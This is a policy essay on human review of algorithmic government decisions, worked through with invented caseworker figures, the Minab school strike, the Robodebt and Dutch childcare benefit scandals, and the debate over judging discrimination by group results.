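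Differences in design partly explain why the two experiments seem to contradict each other. In the American one, candidates were equally qualified, so participants could use the AI's advice to break a tie without making a bad choice. The professionals in the European one had real differences to weigh and money at stake. Neither experiment shows how often a caseworker would notice that a score is based on a false record. But employers often choose among similar candidates, and a reviewer can then follow biased advice every time without making an obvious mistake.

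Reviewers sometimes improve decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault once caused the software to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records. Green also cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

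Explanations have a weaker record. In several studies that Green reviews, they led people to trust wrong advice more. Researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. According to the same article, drivers of automated cars do intervene successfully in danger, and chatbot users do spot factual errors. In both situations, people can see for themselves that something is wrong.

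More recently, *Resume-ing Control* (2026) examined how recruiters who use generative AI perceive and misperceive their control over decisions. Such misperceptions matter for any agency that assesses its oversight by asking staff whether they feel free to disagree.

### A thousand flagged claims

Suppose the software at Marin's agency flags 1,000 claims, 300 of them honest. Caseworkers review them all, refuse the 700 false claims, and correct one in ten of the wrong flags, so 30 honest claimants are approved and 270 are refused. The review lowers the share of refusals that are wrong only from 30 percent to almost 28 percent.

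To correct a wrong flag, a caseworker needs evidence of the mistake, and must notice it and be able to act on it. Suppose 120 of the 300 files contain such evidence. Caseworkers notice it in 60 of them but approve only 30 of those claims, because approving a flagged claim means writing a justification and explaining it to a manager. The table shows what might happen if the agency changed its procedures. All the figures are invented.

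| Change | Files with evidence of the mistake | Mistakes noticed | Mistakes corrected | Honest claimants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60 | 30 | 270 |
| Thirty minutes for each file | 120 | 90 | 45 | 255 |
| Independent evidence, such as a telephone call to the claimant | 240 | 120 | 60 | 240 |
| Authority to reject the software's advice without a special justification | 120 | 60 | 54 | 246 |
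| All of these | 240 | 180 | 162 | 138 |

Each change alone helps only a little, because a mistake that gets past one obstacle to correction usually meets another. Together the changes save 132 more people, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. They also cost money, since raising the time per file from eleven minutes to thirty would add more than 300 hours for every 1,000 files.

The agency could instead ask its supplier to halve the number of wrong flags. If reviewers were no better than before, 135 of the 150 honest claimants still flagged would wrongly lose their benefit, slightly fewer than after all the improvements to the review. An agency that relies on its caseworkers to make up for poor software might do better to spend the money on improving the software.

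The example also helps to assign responsibility for the original 270 refusals, all signed by a caseworker. In 180 cases the file contained no sign of the mistake. Marin's was one of these, since the previous tenant's record looked like any other. In 60 cases the caseworker missed the evidence in the eleven minutes managers allowed. In the remaining 30 she noticed the evidence and refused the claim anyway. Only these 30 refusals come close to being her own fault, and even in those cases managers had made it harder to approve a claim than to refuse it.

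An agency can also mislead itself by counting how often its caseworkers overrule the software. If they overruled one flag in ten at random, they would save the same 30 honest claimants but also pay 70 false claims. Their override rate would rise from 3 to 10 percent, which might look like independence even though they had used no judgement. The agency needs to know how often they overrule wrong flags and how often they overrule correct ones.

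### The strike on a school in Minab

The AI Act does not cover military targeting, but the dispute over a strike on a school in Iran shows how little the phrase "a human decided" can settle. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most reports say that about 120 were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

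Early accounts blamed people for the strike on the Iranian school. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) interviewed former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who described a target list that US Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers examined. Reviewers would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to this account, analysts had missed both the new walls in satellite images and public information about the school. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

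Later reports described a larger role for software in the strike. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the report, but its headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of the causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, had recommended the site. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share information.

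Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in this strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision.

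The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek. The public therefore does not know who approved the target, how long they had to decide or what they saw.

These accounts may all be partly true. Maven could have recommended the target because an old database still listed the building as military, and a person could then have approved it. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. If so, they were in the same position as the caseworkers in the 180 cases above, and more time with the same file would not have helped. The people who maintained the database, cut the staff and set the pace of the strikes would then bear more responsibility than the last person to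 approve the target. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could help only if the software consults new sources, such as the school's own website, instead of rereading the old entry.

### Green's proposal

Green thinks many policies on human oversight contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court relied on the judge to correct a tool it did not fully trust, when it should have asked whether the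 tool was good enough to use.

Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. A public agency would have to justify in writing the use of an algorithm in important decisions before using it. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software is, and he includes facial recognition by the police among them. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could make a decision largely alone if it is reliable and the decision needs little judgement, but people should decide without it if it is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement.

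The agency would have to show that its staff and the software work well together. Developers would first test the combination on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who will use it. The agency would publish its case and could start using the system only after that case had passed a public review. Without adequate evidence, it could not cite its caseworkers as a safeguard. Managers would then be accountable for the whole arrangement and could not leave the caseworker to answer for its failures.

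The Commission's researchers reached a partly similar conclusion. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that continuously monitors results and informs decision-makers about their own performance. It does not propose banning AI systems whose oversight nobody has tested.

One objection to testing human oversight is cost. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A small town could afford only the checklist, which would not show whether its staff notice mistakes. But if thirty cities use the same software, they could share one experiment and then each run cheaper checks.

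Another objection is that testing delays software that may be better than the officials it would replace. Green's standard allows for this in principle, because the agency has to show only that the algorithm improves on human decisions. But he puts the burden of proof entirely on the new system, and it seems fair to ask for some evidence about the old one too.

People may also value a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant may want someone to listen to her before the agency takes away her rent money, even if the answer stays the same. This is a good argument for talking with her, but it gives little support to a review in which the caseworker never speaks to her and has eleven minutes to read the file.

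The evidence since 2021 supports Green's conclusion better than some of his reasons. He emphasised deference to software, but the Dutch studies found no special deference to algorithms, and the European professionals ignored much of the advice. Because reviewers fail in different ways in different settings, it is harder to predict from laboratory studies how the caseworkers in Marin's city will behave.

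### A trial that could settle it

Most of the experiments used invented cases or small payments, and no one's livelihood depended on the outcome. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers in the American hiring experiment, said access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get. A benefits agency has its own data and could run a field trial.

The study would randomly assign caseworkers to three groups. The first would work as they do now. The second would make a provisional decision before seeing the score, have thirty minutes for each file, telephone the claimant, and need no special justification to approve a claim. The third would never see the score. All three would receive a similar mixture of flagged and unflagged claims. Experienced examiners who did not know which group had handled each claim would then investigate it fully to establish whether it was honest.

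Comparing the first group with the third would show whether the software improves caseworkers' decisions. The second group would show how much the improved conditions help. The agency should report wrongful refusals and missed false claims separately, and break both down by ethnic origin and disability, because an average could hide selective adherence.

The trial need not be enormous. Each group needs about 200 wrongly flagged claims to give an 80 percent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, an increase in the share of wrong flags corrected from one in ten to one in five. If 30 percent of flags are wrong, that means about 670 flagged claims per group, or 2,000 in total. At an hour per claim, examiners would need a little over one working year to check them. The real number would be higher because claims handled by the same caseworker are not independent, and unflagged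 claims need checking too. Results for small minorities would also require many more cases, which several cities could pool.

The agency should keep paying every claimant until the examiners have finished, so that nobody loses a home because of a review that may turn out to be worthless. The city council should also decide beforehand how many wrongful refusals it would accept, because managers with a target for cutting fraud will be tempted to call any result good enough.

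## Who discovers wrongful decisions, stops them and pays for them

Few agencies test their caseworkers that strictly, so wrongful decisions usually come to light in other ways. Human rights lawyers want the state to guarantee a remedy when everyone else fails. Sceptics doubt that guarantee when the state made the wrongful decisions, since ministers would have to admit the mistake and find the money. They point out that campaigners had to sue to end SyRI and to challenge South Africa's grant checks. Defenders of the state's role reply that campaigners can only complain, and that stopping a scheme and repaying its victims requires a court, a parliament or a treasury.

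Australia's Robodebt scandal and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal test both claims, because official inquiries have reconstructed who knew what, and when.

### How Robodebt produced a debt

The Australian government tried to recover overpaid social security benefits between July 2015 and November 2019 through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

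People on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the scheme's software spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could show otherwise.

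Kayla Briggs, an invented warehouse worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and claims no benefits. In January she loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight.

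| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with the scheme's 10 percent penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

Both columns add up to the same annual income of A$26,000, and Briggs has reported everything correctly. The software would have found no debt if her employer had told the tax office that she worked only until December, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a former student in almost the same situation, who had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a study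 allowance.

Averaging works for people with a steady wage but fails for those with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits. The Conversation cites official statistics from 2014 showing that about 53 percent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

### What happened to the human checks

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but they treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, examined Robodebt in 2022 and 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Compliance officers used to review the roughly 20,000 files a year that were most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

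The new scheme aimed to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without staff. Recipients had to explain the discrepancy online, and if they didn't, the software calculated a debt from the average. From September 2016 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously handled in a year. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website.

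Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business, and some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaged income. By 27 January 2017 it had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

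Having a caseworker approve each debt would have helped only if the caseworker had evidence such as the employers' pay records. The annual total did not show that Kayla Briggs had stopped work in December.

### The warnings

Officials at Human Services proposed the scheme in June 2014 without identifying any legal obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In November the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received internal advice that averaging did not comply with the legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, therefore received a paper in February 2015 saying that the scheme would need a change in the law.

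But the version that went to the cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It claimed the method of assessing income would stay the same and said no legislation was necessary. The cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015. The government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through what became Robodebt.

The public learned of the problems in December 2016, when many accounts of false debts appeared in newspapers and on social media. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, explained the averaging error in a letter to the human services minister. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, but ministers defended it and attacked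 its critics.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in early 2017. Social Services gave him a new internal opinion that averaging was permissible "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials also gave him the 2014 warning but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with it. His April report found that the system produced accurate debts from the available information. This gave ministers a new defence of Robodebt, and for years they cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

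The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, did better. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because it was based on averaging. The tribunal accepted the method in another 114 decisions, but the Royal Commission found that it had not considered the relevant law in those. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in each case without appealing, but kept using averaging for everyone else. First-level decisions were not public, so most recipients could not know that others had won.

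One of these cases and an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, led Social Services to consult a private law firm. The firm advised in a draft opinion of August 2018 that the method was unlawful. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised, and the scheme ran for another fifteen months.

### The lawsuits and the refunds

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. After government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish what Masterton owed, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping that this would end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September he advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady wage. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop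 relying on averaging alone, and later that month it agreed to a court declaration to the same effect in Amato's case.

The law firm Gordon Legal began a class action on the day of the announcement. It would charge a fee only if it won, and it promised to pay the government's legal costs if the claimants lost. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for the money it had collected. The government then promised to refund those payments and cancel the remaining debts. By the time it settled the lawsuit that November, it had refunded A$707.9 million.

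The settlement added A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. After legal costs, that came to roughly A$260 each for about 394,000 people. Judge Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful.

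The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action asked to reopen the settlement. They wanted to sue for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials harm someone by knowingly or recklessly exceeding their powers. A year later the government agreed to settle again. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, called it potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

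Beach (2026) approved the new agreement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid a false debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who repaid nothing, or who owed at least as much as the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. For the first time, people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

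About 116,000 people registered, 34.4 percent of those eligible. The judge did not take this as a sign of satisfaction or discontent, because many victims struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Their difficulty is also a reason to prefer the method of the 2021 settlement, which did not require registration. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments to continue until March 2027 and individual ones to begin in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

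Suing on behalf of so many people also required private money. A company that finances lawsuits for profit had paid for much of the second case, and it asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation. Beach allowed A$35 million. He accepted that probably no other funder would have taken the case and that without funding the victims might have received nothing more.

### Findings against individuals

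The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison, who became prime minister in 2018, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". He knew the scheme involved averaging and that his department had said it needed legislation, but did not ask why the cabinet paper said the opposite. Morrison rejected the findings. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister in early 2017, had abused his power by using benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

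Six people went before the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates serious corruption in the federal government. According to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”*, the commission initially declined to investigate. When it did, a deputy took charge because the commissioner had a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet paper, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services.

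It did not refer either official to prosecutors. Their key admissions cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial, and it considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators who can compel answers may learn more, but a prosecutor may then be unable to use those answers. The government took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

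A separate disciplinary inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. They included Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. Those still employed faced sanctions such as fines and demotions, but the two former department heads had already left.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question, which would have made it much harder to omit this information in 2015. It also recommended a duty for departments to assist the Ombudsman, a way to discipline former agency heads, and a six-year limit on recovering old benefit debts. For automated decisions, it proposed a consistent legal framework, with plain explanations and rules that outside experts could inspect. It also proposed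 a body to audit the systems.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman. Reform of automated decisions has been slower. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still asking for stronger regulation of these decisions.

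### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch scandal concerned an allowance that covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settles the account after the year ends. In 2013, television reports about gangs that had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits caused an outcry, and members of parliament demanded a tougher approach to fraud.

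That year the administration began using a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. The model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it received a higher score, although many foreign residents were entitled to the allowance.

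The official who received a high-scoring application saw the score but no reasons for it. So she might ask a mother for every invoice and bank statement without knowing what to look for, or that the mother's nationality was one reason she was selected. Amnesty also warned of a feedback loop. If officials check foreigners more often, they find more mistakes among them, and a model that learns from the results will rate foreigners as even riskier.

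Officials also selected people by nationality without using the model. When they suspected a little over a hundred Ghanaian applicants of fraud, they requested data on all of the roughly 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat. In 2014 the team stopped the allowances of more than two hundred families who used one agency in Eindhoven, before it had established that any particular family had done something wrong. Many of these families had an immigrant background.

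### Repaying everything

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the administration concluded she was entitled to no allowance for that year. It believed the law left it no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €14,000. The allowance covers €12,000, and the mother owes the other €2,000 but has proof of paying only €1,600. The undocumented €400 is just under 3 percent of the total cost. A proportionate rule would reclaim that percentage of her allowance, about €340. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to repay the full €12,000, about 35 times as much, even though the childminder had already received the money.

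Many families faced such demands for several years at once. The administration also refused affordable payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, often with little or no evidence. People lost their savings, their homes and sometimes their relationships.

The risk model and the repayment rule each made the other more harmful. The model selected which parents officials would check, and the rule turned a small shortfall into a ruinous debt. If the rule had been proportionate, the discrimination would still have been unlawful, but most of the extra checks would have cost parents hundreds of euros rather than tens of thousands.

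### How the Dutch scandal came out

In 2014, Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency in Eindhoven, began to contest the decisions on the parents' behalf. She kept finding that files were incomplete and that officials could not say what her clients had done. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, investigated and reported in August 2017 that the administration had treated 232 families with disproportionate severity. He recommended compensation but could not order it, and the families received none for more than two years.

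One of the administration's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had already advised it in an internal memo in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards the families in Eindhoven and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020. Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned the government, even though Omtzigt's own party was part of it. From 2018, the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL published what they had learned from parents, officials and leaked documents. The work of all four helped show that the treatment of the Eindhoven families was part of a wider practice.

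Change came quickly once pressure had built. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its earlier interpretation and held that the same legislation allowed the administration to reclaim a proportionate amount. The next month an advisory committee found that the administration had been institutionally biased against the Eindhoven parents. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December.

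A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. The committee blamed the government and the tax administration, as well as the legislators who had passed such harsh rules and the judges who had upheld them. The whole government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won that election, and he led the next government.

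The Dutch data protection authority reported on the use of nationality in July 2020. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for keeping data on applicants' dual nationality that it did not need and for using nationality in a discriminatory way. In April 2022 it added a fine of €3.7 million for a secret list of more than 270,000 people whom officials had linked to possible fraud, often without good reason. The finance ministry was legally responsible for both fines, so the money went from one part of the state to another. Amnesty's report, like the fines, came after the government had fallen. The authority and Amnesty established how the discrimination had worked, which the Ombudsman's 2017 report had not done, but they did not end the harm.

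Since December 2020, each parent the government recognises as a victim has been entitled to at least €30,000. Almost 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them by 2025. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but many were still waiting for a decision. Ministers set aside €500 million for compensation in March 2020, and the cost has since grown to more than €5 billion. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. They considered the administration immune from prosecution as part of the state and saw no sign that individual officials had committed crimes.

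### The two cases compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | November 2014, eight months before the scheme began | 2014, when families in Eindhoven lost their allowances |
| Who gave it | Staff at the Department of Social Services | The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez |
| Who could have stopped the harm | Department heads and ministers, from early 2015 | The tax administration and its ministers, at the latest after the Ombudsman's report in August 2017, and the Council of State in its earlier judgments |
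| Who did | The government in November 2019, facing two test cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | The Council of State, which ended the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, and then the government |
| Who paid | Taxpayers: about A$750 million in refunds, A$112 million from 2022, and up to A$548.5 million from 2026 | Taxpayers: at least €30,000 for each recognised parent since December 2020 |
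| Sanctions on individuals | Disciplinary findings in 2024 and two findings of corruption in 2026, but no prosecutions | A junior minister resigned in 2019 and the government in 2021, but no prosecutions |

In both countries, about five years passed between the first warning and the decision that ended the practice. Ignorance explains little of that delay, because each government had a written warning from its own staff by March 2017, and Australia's had one before it sent its first letter.

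A better explanation is that both agencies could correct an individual case without changing the rule behind it. Human Services lost hundreds of cases before the tribunal, but each loss affected only one debt. It could also reduce Masterton's debt to zero for less than a judgment that applied to everyone would have cost. Ilse Marin's agency likewise restored her rent support after five months but left the threshold of 70 in place. The Australian departments had agreed on rules for referring important tribunal decisions and considering appeals, but Human Services largely ignored those rules. Publishing the decisions, as the Royal Commission recommended, would let lawyers and journalists count the losses themselves.

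In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman, Van Zutphen, reached the right conclusion but could not enforce it. The Australian ombudsman reached the wrong conclusion that year because the officials he was investigating misled him. An independent body therefore needs a reliable way to obtain documents and someone with power who must act on its findings, and neither country had provided both.

Sceptics are right that neither government corrected itself until outsiders forced it to. Lawyers, journalists and recipients discovered most of the wrongdoing, partly at their own expense. But stopping the harm and paying for it required the state, because no campaign group could have refunded A$750 million or overturned the all-or-nothing rule. Several people who worked for the state, such as Palmen and the tribunal members, also got it right early, although the state as a whole did not reliably notice or admit the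 harm.

### Who answered for it personally

Taxpayers, including the victims themselves, paid almost the entire cost. This was fair to the people who needed compensation, since no official could have paid such sums. But it also meant that liability put little pressure on those who made the decisions, especially since payment came due years later, when other ministers had to find the money.

By Bovens's definition, there was eventually a good deal of accountability, but it came too late. The Royal Commission held 303 hours of hearings, the Dutch committee questioned the prime minister, and several careers suffered. If someone had asked Withnell the same questions in March 2015, or the Dutch tax administration after the Ombudsman's report, hundreds of thousands of Australians and many Dutch families might have been spared. By 2026 the two officials found corrupt had left their posts, and the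 evidence against them could be used for a public finding but not for a trial.

The Dutch government's resignation was more dramatic than anything in Australia, but it did not distinguish between ministers who had known a lot and those who had known nothing. Thompson's warning about leaders who take responsibility and suffer little applies to the prime minister, who stayed in office for another three and a half years. The Australian findings identify exactly who misled whom, but they came more than a decade after the first of those acts. Such a distant prospect may not do much to deter a public servant tempted to omit an awkward legal opinion.

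### Scandals that nobody found

Two cases cannot show who usually discovers wrongful decisions, especially when both became famous. Both schemes harmed enough people to attract lawyers and reporters. Smaller schemes may never do so, and wrongful decisions that nobody discovered are missing from the record.

The selection also leaves out mistakes that were caught early. When an official spots a faulty rule before launch, or an auditor has it changed after a month, there is no scandal to study. Governments may catch many more mistakes than these cases suggest. Estimating how many would require choosing a sample of systems regardless of whether anyone had complained, and independently checking the decisions in each.

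The cases are also not good evidence about AI in particular. Robodebt's central error was a division that a clerk could have done on paper. Software mattered because it made the error easy to repeat 20,000 times a week. A law that covers only systems that learn from data might not have applied to Robodebt. The Dutch model did learn from data, but the team that stopped the allowances in Eindhoven acted on its own suspicions, and the ruinous debts came from a reading of the law that judges had endorsed. The tax administration removed nationality from the model in October 2018, but for another year parents who could not account for a few hundred euros still had to repay the full allowance.

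## Whether equal opportunity must be judged by results for minority groups

Taking nationality out of a model does not ensure that foreigners and citizens fare equally. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a rule to choose which students to check for improper claims. The rule gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents. Students with a non-European migration background fitted these descriptions more often, so the rule rated them as risky more often. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this disparity went unnoticed for over ten years, while the rule scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

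Some hold that whoever runs a system, including an agency like DUO, must compare the system's results for different groups and correct any differences they cannot justify. Others reply that equal opportunity means applying the same rules to every individual, and that correcting the results for a group is itself discrimination.

### The case for looking at results

The US Supreme Court endorsed looking at results in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. When that became illegal in 1965, the company began requiring a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for better jobs, although white employees who met neither requirement were doing those jobs well. The Court unanimously held that, whatever its intent, an employer may not use a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless the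 requirement relates to the job.

Software strengthens this argument because it can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that trains software to find good employees and defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work and so arrive late more often, the software will rate them lower even if they do better work than their colleagues. An investigator would find this problem by comparing results between groups, but not by looking for prejudice.

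People who think equal opportunity must be judged by results do not usually demand equal numbers. Under EU law, an organisation may keep a rule that disadvantages a group if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

### The case for treating individuals alike

The opposing view also draws on a Supreme Court case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to promote firefighters and then discarded the results, because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Frank Ricci, a white firefighter with dyslexia, had paid someone to record the textbooks for him and had passed. The Court held, five to four, that the city had discriminated against him and others because of their race. People who hold this view say Ricci had a right to fair treatment as an individual, and better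 results for a group could not make up for what he lost.

They add that groups can differ for reasons an employer did not cause, such as the schools their members attended. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, called the federal hiring guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making", according to Knappenberger (2026) in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. An employer who fears a lawsuit can avoid one by quietly hiring to meet a quota.

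The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a result can be corrected in more than one way. If punctuality is a poor predictor of how well someone works, the company can stop counting it for everyone, which treats individuals alike and also narrows the gap. Adding points to every immigrant's score would treat individuals differently, and US law has prohibited adjusting employment test scores by race or sex since 1991. The hard cases involve a criterion that predicts something useful but also puts a minority at a disadvantage.

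### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for deciding when unequal results deserve attention. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate.

Suppose 200 men and 80 women apply to an employer, whose software selects 100 of the men and 28 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 35 percent for women, a ratio of 0.7, so the employer fails the test, which requires at least 0.8. If the software had selected four more women, their rate would be 40 percent and the ratio exactly 0.8. The employer could check whether the software uses a criterion that needlessly excludes women, but opponents of the rule fear that it would simply add four women to the list.

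Failing the test does not prove discrimination, since the employer can still show that its criteria relate to the job. The ratio is also a crude measure. If half the men get an interview but only three of ten women do, the ratio is 0.6, and one more interview for a woman would raise it to 0.8. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and interview rates of 50 percent for men and 42 percent for women, the ratio is 0.84. The employer passes, although 800 fewer women than men got an interview, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. The guidelines therefore also let agencies consider statistical significance.

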